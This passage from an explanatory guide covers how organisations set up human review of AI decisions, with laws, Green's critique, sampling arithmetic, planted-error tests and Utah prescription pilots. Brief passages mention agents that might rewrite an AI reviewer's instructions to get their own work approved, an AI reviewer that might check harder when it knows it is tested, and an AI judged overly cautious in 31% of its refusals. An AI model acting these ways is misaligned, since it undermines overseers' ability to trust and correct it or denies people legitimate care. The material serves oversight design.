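California's privacy regulator has meanwhile written its own test of human involvement. Its regulations cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, a person in significant decisions, including hiring, pay, assigning work and dismissal. Software doesn't count as a replacement if a human reviewer does three things:

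- knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision;
- analyzes that output along with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

Businesses that use software without such a reviewer must tell people in advance and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a person. Those already using such systems have until January 1, 2027, to comply. The test resembles the European guidelines, but meeting it exempts an employer from the rules, so an employer with a competent reviewer on every decision has no duty under them to offer an appeal.

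Other American rules mostly concern discrimination. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and required them to tell workers when they use it for decisions such as hiring and discipline. California's civil rights regulations have applied similar principles since October 2025. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring and promotion tools, but employers have argued that their tools fall outside the law because people make the final decision. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that included an appeal, with human review where technically feasible, but lawmakers postponed it before it took effect.

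### When AI supervises AI

All these rules protect people, so none gives an AI agent a right to an explanation or a review. A company can let one model grade another's code or a classifier block an agent's commands without a person approving anything. Employment law does not apply unless the result affects a worker or an applicant.

If one AI scores a delivery driver, a second checks the score and a third closes the driver's account, the decision is still solely automated under Article 22. Articles 14 and 26 require oversight by "natural persons", so a company can use an AI monitor to help its human overseer but not to replace that person.

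The AI Act can also apply to AI agents indirectly, depending on what they are used for. If several agents together run a hiring system, the system is high-risk and will need human oversight from December 2027, including oversight of what the agents do to each other's work. The Act won't require this oversight if the same agents write a video game, even though they can spread errors or cheating there too.

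### Green's objection

All of this assumes that human reviewers can do what the law expects. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He argues that people mostly can't do this. They defer to bad advice, override good advice and often do no better even with an explanation of the algorithm. The radiologists and testers described earlier did somewhat different jobs, but their results are consistent with his argument.

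Green also argues that a rule which doesn't work can do harm. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can point to the person who will check it, which makes the system look safer than it is. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software's maker can blame that person. Green proposes instead that agencies show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it effectively. Under this proposal, the public could then review that evidence and reject the system.

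Green wrote about governments, which answer to voters, so this remedy is harder to apply to a private employer. Bargaining with workers over new systems may be the nearest substitute. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consultation with workers preserved the productivity gains from new technology and improved job quality.

The main reply to Green is that human review does more than catch errors. A courier whose account is closed overnight gets a reason and someone to appeal to, and can go to court if either is missing. The Amsterdam drivers could challenge Uber only because the law gave them rights to human involvement and an explanation. Their case also supports Green, since Uber already had two people checking each decision and cited those checks to defend its system.

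The reply works better for appeals than for routine sign-off. Suppose software issues 1,000 warnings a month and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who has to sign off on every warning is looking for an error in one case out of 20. If 40 of the wrongly warned workers appeal, along with 60 others, the reviewer sees 100 cases, of which 40% are wrong, and each comes with information from someone who was there. The other ten wrongly warned workers keep their warnings, perhaps because they didn't know they could appeal.

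## How to set up human checkpoints that catch errors

At a human checkpoint, a person either reviews an AI's decision before it takes effect and can change it, or examines it later. Where an organization puts its reviewers matters as much as whether it has any, because a reviewer who hears appeals sees fewer cases than one who signs off on everything, and a larger share of those cases contain errors. To set up checkpoints, the organization lists the decisions the AI makes, sorts them by harm, and chooses a checkpoint for each. It then puts one person in charge, gives that person what the job requires, measures how many errors the checkpoints catch, and agrees in advance which results will lead it to tighten or loosen the review.

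### List the decisions

The list should include every decision that AI makes, approves or in practice settles. A firm can compile it from written procedures in an afternoon. Watching staff and reading system logs takes longer but reveals the decisions that people sign off without reading, such as a rota that a manager publishes without looking at it. The list should also cover decisions not to act. Software that flags 40 workers for poor performance has also cleared everyone else, and wrongly clearing someone produces no paperwork. If incidents keep arising from decisions that aren't on the list, the firm probably relied too much on its written procedures.

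Each entry should also record the AI's instructions. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes an online experiment, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, that paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. When they reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. Other participants had a machine report for them. About 75% of those who wrote explicit rules for the machine asked for honest reports, compared with 12% to 16% of those who set a dial between accuracy and profit.

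No one could earn more than sixty cents, so the figures may not apply to a workplace. But managers often give AI a goal in the same way, such as filling vacancies faster, without specifying the method. Those entries need closer review because nobody has had to write down or defend how the AI may reach the goal.

### Sort them by harm

The firm then asks how much harm a wrong decision would do and how hard it would be to undo. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it similarly demands more evidence for riskier trials of medical AI in the state. EDPS (2026), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, advises stronger and more formal oversight for riskier decisions.

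| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Assigning a shift: appeal | Sending a clumsy reply to a customer: later sample |
| Serious harm | Holding back a worker's pay: prompt sample and a fast appeal | Dismissing a worker or deleting live data: stop before action |

A firm could instead sort decisions for review by how routine they look, or have the AI refer cases where its confidence is low. Both methods cost little, and referral sends people some of the cases that need human review. But sorting can miss errors in decisions that look routine, and referral can miss errors the AI makes with high confidence, so both work better alongside other checks than in place of them.

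Errors can often be undone only for a limited time. If a firm keeps backups for 30 days, a monthly sample might catch a wrong deletion too late to reverse it. Small errors can also add up. For example, 10,000 wrong charges of $2 cost customers $20,000. The sorting has failed if staff put nearly everything in the most serious group, or if a serious incident comes from a group that nobody thought worth checking.

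### Choose a stop, a sample or an appeal

| Checkpoint | When it suits | Main weakness | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before action | Few decisions, with serious harm that is hard to undo | Delay, and attention that fades | People approve almost everything within seconds |
| Later sample | Many decisions, with time to correct them | Errors outside the sample stand | The sample finds nothing while customers report faults |
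| Appeal | Someone affected knows about the decision and can explain what went wrong | Errors that nobody complains about | Hardly anyone appeals, or nobody ever wins |

One decision can have more than one checkpoint. A firm might hold every dismissal until a person has reviewed it, review a sample of the warnings that lead to dismissals, and allow appeals against both. The design starts with the legal minimum, because some laws already require a person to make the decision or hear an appeal.

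A sample should include enough of each kind of decision. Utah learned this from an earlier pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Under the original terms, physicians had to approve every renewal at first, but the company could leave this stage after 250 renewals in total. Its list had 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, so 250 renewals would have averaged about 1.3 per drug. The state later required 250 renewals for each group of medications.

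### Put one person in charge

Every checkpoint needs a named person responsible for how well it works. A committee can bring more knowledge, but each member may assume someone else has checked. The software's vendor knows the system best but has a reason to defend it. Naming a safety lead helped even in teams of AI agents. In Utah's pilots, every prescription is issued under a particular physician's license, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or set aside money for claims.

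Naming a reviewer can, on its own, just give the firm someone to blame. *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* describes how Poland's public employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined the help they got. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy caseloads and little training, and nobody had told them when an override was justified. Some of their managers discouraged or banned overrides because they attracted attention from above.

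The person in charge therefore needs three things:

- **Evidence from outside the supervising AI.** If an AI reviewer summarizes a case, anything it overlooked will probably be missing from the summary too. The human needs the original records, the affected person's account or the result of running the program.
- **Enough time.** The firm should time some careful reviews and assign only as many cases as fit in the working day. If the cases don't fit, a random sample with a proper check is usually better than a glance at everything.
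- **Power to reverse the decision.** Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm summarizing an EDPS brief, lists the ability to intervene without fear of repercussions among the conditions for effective oversight.

The firm can test for all three by asking the person to describe the last decision they reversed and what happened to them afterwards. If they can't think of one, either the AI has made very few mistakes or the person isn't acting as a real check on it.

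### Work out how many cases to check

Suppose a share p of decisions is wrong and a reviewer notices a share c of the errors they look at. A randomly chosen case then has a p × c chance of revealing an error, and the chance of finding at least one error in n cases is

1 − (1 − p × c)ⁿ.

If 1% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer is perfect (c = 1), the firm needs about 300 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If the reviewer notices only 13.6% of errors, the rate for Anthropic's testers, it needs about 2,200. At two minutes a case, the work grows from 10 hours to 73. A close approximation for any 95% target is

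cases needed = 3 / (p × c).

A review can find no errors even when the error rate is high. If a reviewer who notices a fraction c of errors checks n cases and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3 / (n × c). For 300 cases, that is 1% if the reviewer notices every error, but more than 7% if the reviewer notices only 13.6% of them.

The size of the sample matters more than its share of the total. A 10% sample is 20 cases for a firm that makes 200 decisions a month, and 10,000 cases for one that makes 100,000. The small firm learns almost nothing, while the large firm probably pays for more checking than it needs. It usually makes more sense to base the number of cases on the error rate the firm can tolerate.

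Reviewers may prefer to check suspicious cases because they find more errors per hour that way, but a firm needs a random sample to estimate how common errors are among the decisions nobody checked. It can use both methods as long as it keeps the results separate. The random sample is too small if months of clean results still can't rule out an error rate the firm would consider unacceptable.

### Plant errors to measure the catch rate

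A firm can't learn c from ordinary work, because it doesn't know about the errors its reviewers missed. To estimate c, it can plant errors based on past mistakes among real cases and count how many the reviewers find. The system has to keep the planted cases from taking effect, as in Anthropic's study.

Suppose a reviewer finds 30 of 50 planted errors, a catch rate of 60%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Planting 200 errors would roughly halve the width of that range. If the same reviewer found six real errors in 1,000 sampled cases, the best estimate of the true number is 6 / 0.6 = 10. That implies an error rate of about 1%, with about four errors missed.

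Putting all 50 errors in one test batch takes perhaps a day, but people catch more errors when errors are common, so the result would overstate their ordinary performance. Planting one error per 100 real cases gives a better estimate but requires 5,000 cases, or about 21 days' work for someone who checks 240 a day. A firm can use the quick test to rule out a hopeless arrangement, since reviewers who miss most errors in a dense batch are unlikely to do better with a sparse one.

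*Human review*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests a "mystery shopping" exercise in which the organization gives reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful. It also suggests recording when and why reviewers challenge the AI. If reviewers find every planted error while customers keep reporting faults, the planted errors are too easy or of the wrong kind.

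Many organizations track a simpler figure, the share of AI decisions that people override. It cannot replace a catch rate, because two firms with the same override rate can catch different shares of the AI's errors.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Good AI, attentive reviewer | Poor AI, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10 | 50 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 18% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
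| Errors that get through | 1 | 41 |

Both firms could report that their staff agree with the AI more than 99% of the time. In a similar real case in Spain, an external audit of Viogén, a system that scores the risk of repeat violence in domestic abuse cases, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time. As People Managing People points out, that could mean the model is very good or that officers no longer reach their own conclusions. Planting cases with deliberately wrong scores could help show which explanation is right, provided the trial kept those cases well away from real victims.

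### Set the results that change the review

The firm should decide what would tighten or loosen a review before it sees any results. It could loosen review on a fixed date, which makes staffing easy to plan, or only after good results, which may take much longer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy uses results to decide this for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. It requires physicians to check 250 requests before the prescriptions go out. If they agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions (at most four disagreements), they check another 1,000 after the prescriptions go out. If they agree with more than 99% of those (at most nine disagreements), they move to a monthly random sample.

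It should take less evidence to tighten human review than to loosen it. If a severe adverse event, data breach or critical system failure occurs in the state's newer pilots, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. One serious event can justify this because a few weeks of unnecessary review do far less harm than a repeat of the event. Closer review should also resume when the AI model or its instructions change, since the earlier results came from a different system.

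Whoever profits from looser review shouldn't be the only one to approve it. In Utah, for example, the state also has to agree to the change. An organization's rules for changing the review aren't working if it moves a threshold after missing it, or has a threshold so lax that nothing could trigger it.

### Utah's acne pilot

A one-year pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026, combines stops, samples and appeals. Nolla Health, a start-up, lets an AI issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with an app, and the AI can choose only from approved treatments that go on the skin. Oversight loosens in stages:

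1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a sample.

Accounts of the review schedule differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly sampling in the third. The state's page and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describe two physicians independently approving each prescription in the first stage, reviews at least weekly in the second, and a monthly sample of 10% in the third. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients, bringing the total to about 600.

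Those numbers limit which errors the pilot can detect. The table assumes that each patient gets one prescription and that the physicians find no errors. It gives the highest error rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. The last column also assumes that physicians notice 70% of errors, because people found 70% of targets in the image-search experiment when targets were rare.

| Cases checked | Perfect physicians | Physicians who notice 70% |
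|---|---|---|
| 100 (first stage) | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 500 (first two stages) | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 1,250 (first two stages of Legion's pilot) | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The pilot can therefore detect common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction to a wrong prescription, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients had one. It would take about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The final sample could also miss errors. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, physicians who checked 10% of them and caught every error in those they checked would have a 63% chance of finding at least one error in a given month.

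To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If the number of cases is small, the AI can pass the agreement test by luck. Even if physicians disagree with the AI on 8% of cases in the long run, there is about an 18% chance that they will disagree on five or fewer of the first 100.

The agreement rate also depends on whose opinion counts. In the first five months of Doctronic's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. The AI would miss a 95% threshold if only the first physician's opinion counted, but meet it if either physician's approval were enough, so the organization has to choose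 the measure before it sees the results.

Physicians also judged 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious. If that applies to all its refusals, the first physician disagreed with about 15 of every 100 decisions, and more than half of those disagreements were about refusals, so a company that checked only approvals would miss most of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that Doctronic graded the disagreements by medical risk, and that none of the reported cases rated above "minor-to-moderate". Grading by risk is more useful than measuring agreement alone, which would count a missing detail in a patient's history the same as a dangerous combination of drugs.

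The acne pilot's numbers seem reasonable for skin treatments that a patient can stop using, especially since patients have weekly check-ins and can reach a physician at any hour. They would be too small for drugs where a rare mistake can kill. Doctronic's list includes the blood thinner apixaban. As another safeguard, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI, and they can send any renewal to a physician. A pharmacist who knows the patient may spot a problem that a random sample would probably miss.

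### Remedies for inattentive reviewers

When a reviewer misses too many planted errors, the organization has several remedies to try, and some common ones have done badly in tests.

Explanations can make people trust an AI's wrong answers, though they are popular because a developer can add them without hiring anyone. Training reviewers in how AI fails is an alternative, but wrong advice misled even physicians with such training. A firm can test either remedy cheaply by giving it to half its reviewers and comparing how many planted errors each half catches. The remedy has failed if reviewers become faster or more confident without catching more errors.

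Reviewers could also record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer, so that its recommendation doesn't become the default. The evidence that this helps is indirect, but it also lets the firm measure how much the AI influences reviewers. If a reviewer agrees with the AI on 80% of cases when judging first and on 97% when the AI's answer comes first, the AI's answer is probably changing many of the reviewer's decisions. That isn't always bad, since the AI may be right, so the firm should look at the cases where the reviewer's own judgment differs from the AI's answer. Judging every case from scratch gives up much of the time the AI saves, but a random tenth of cases may be enough.

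Rotating reviewers should limit fatigue, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Rotation can be worthwhile for a job that people already do fairly well, such as watching for faults in a plant, but it can't help reviewers who don't know how to answer the question they're given. Frequent handovers can also leave reviewers without the background they need to notice something odd.

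Disagreement logs record what the reviewer saw, why they rejected the AI's recommendation and what happened next. An enterprise architect interviewed by People Managing People said many firms keep only the final decision. A log helps find rules that keep producing bad recommendations, but it doesn't make reviewers pay attention. It can even discourage disagreement if only reviewers who disagree have to fill in a form. Asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements too would make the burden more equal.

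Reviewers also ask for help less often when it is costly. Krass reports that in the control group of Wiles and colleagues' org-chart experiment, 98% of managers asked for another review when it was free and 45% when it was costly. If extra reviews are free, reviewers send almost everything to a second person, who then has too much to read, but if the cost to them is too high, they let doubtful cases through. The firm could give each reviewer a limited number of free second opinions and raise the limit if those opinions often change the result.

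Another easy remedy is to tell reviewers how common errors are, which made AI reviewers check more carefully. People may not respond as strongly, but a firm that has measured its error rate has little reason to withhold it from them.

### Software that recommends dismissals

Suppose a warehouse company's software recommends dismissing 40 pickers a month for slow work. The company's list of decisions should include the speed target, each score, the warnings, the recommendation and the decision not to flag anyone else. A warning is fairly easy to cancel, but a dismissed picker may be unable to pay the rent, and getting the job back months later doesn't undo that. The company therefore holds every dismissal until a person has decided on it, checks a sample of the warnings and allows appeals against both.

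The person in charge could be the shift manager, who knows the pickers but may have to meet a target that depends on their speed. A manager from another site has less at stake but doesn't know the pickers as well. The outside manager could decide after hearing from both the picker and the shift manager. The evidence should include scanner faults, the weight of the orders, approved absences and the scores of everyone else on the shift. If the whole shift was slow, the problem may be the target.

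Reviewing 40 cases at 45 minutes each takes 30 hours a month. If the reviewer knows that the AI recommended dismissal in every case, hiding the recommendation doesn't hide the AI's answer. The company can mix in ten files on pickers the software did not flag and have the reviewer judge all 50 before learning which are which. This adds 7.5 hours and helps show whether the software misses people it should have flagged.

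The mixed files also guard against managers reviewing some people much less carefully than others. The ICO describes a manager who weighs up the whole profile of a successful job applicant but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. A manager could treat dismissals the same way, thinking hard about the pickers they want to keep and clicking through the rest.

Sampling arithmetic doesn't help much with only forty decisions a month, since even a perfect reviewer would need more than seven months to see 300 decisions. Planted cases are more informative. The company can take closed cases from another site, remove the names and change one decisive fact, such as adding approved sick leave on the slow days. It shouldn't send a letter on a planted case, and the reviewer shouldn't be able to recognize the picker.

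The company might decide to suspend a rule and recheck earlier warnings based on it if three of the rule's recommendations fail for the same reason in a month. It might review fewer warnings after sampling several hundred and finding few errors. But it has little reason to stop reviewing dismissals, since 30 hours a month is a small amount of work when 40 people's jobs are at stake. The checkpoint isn't working if pickers keep winning appeals on facts the reviewer could have looked up.

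### AI agents whose code is reviewed by AI

A software company has different problems, because it makes far more decisions and can undo most of them. Suppose its AI agents produce 2,000 code changes a month and an AI reviews all of them. An engineer approves the 100 riskiest before they take effect, such as those that delete customer data, move money or change who can access data. That group should also include any change to the AI reviewer's instructions, since an agent that can rewrite them could get its own work approved.

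The other 1,900 changes go ahead, and engineers later examine a random sample. Suppose 2% of the changes contain a serious fault and an engineer notices half of these faults. Each sampled change then has a 1% chance of revealing one, so the company needs to sample about 300 changes for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes each, the reviews take 100 hours. Spreading them over three months reduces the work to about 33 hours a month but may leave a fault in use for longer. The company should move a kind of change into the group that waits if a fault in it would corrupt records beyond repair.

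The owner of each part of the code is a sensible person to put in charge of its checkpoint, because the owner will have to deal with any failures. Besides the agent's description and the AI reviewer's comments, the owner needs separate evidence of whether the code works, such as the results of running it on realistic data with tests the agent didn't write. Fault reports from customers and reports of broken tests from the agents can prompt a second review of approved code, provided somebody reads them.

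The company can easily test the AI reviewer with planted errors, since it can check 300 faulty changes without getting tired. The company shouldn't tell the AI about the test, because it might then check more carefully than usual. Engineers should review some of the same faulty changes, so that the company can count the errors that both miss. The company must also automatically block the planted changes from going live, whatever the reviewers decide.

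After a serious incident, an engineer could again review every change of the kind that caused it, until several hundred have passed without a similar fault. Replacing the model that writes or reviews the code should restart the test. The system is failing if the AI reviewer leaves more and more comments but the number of faults reaching customers doesn't fall.

### When to remove a checkpoint

A checkpoint that catches nothing delays work and uses up attention that people could spend catching errors elsewhere. Suppose developers answer 5,000 permission prompts a month at 30 seconds each, which takes about 42 hours, and five of the commands are dangerous. An AI classifier also checks every command. In Anthropic's study, people stopped six of 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. At that rate, the prompts would stop one additional dangerous command about every three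 years, and answering them would take nearly 1,500 hours over that time.

That could still be worthwhile if the one command would have destroyed the company. But developers would probably prevent more harm by spending those hours reading plans, which they reject far more often, or restricting what the agent can access. Removing the prompts may also speed up the work. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though the teams that chose it may already have been different.

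Two common objections to human checkpoints are that people slow everything down and that they are present but can't really intervene. People Managing People warns that fixing one problem can make the other worse. A firm that cuts checkpoints to speed up work may leave its remaining reviewers with even less power. It should therefore find out why a checkpoint catches nothing before removing it.

If reviewers miss all 50 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is probably below 6%. That is much stronger evidence that the checkpoint isn't working than finding no real errors, because there may have been none to find. The firm should then give the reviewers more time and better evidence and test them again. If they still find almost nothing, the firm can remove the checkpoint from a random half of the low-risk decisions and compare incidents, complaints and delays with the other half. People affected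 by those decisions should keep their right to appeal in both halves.
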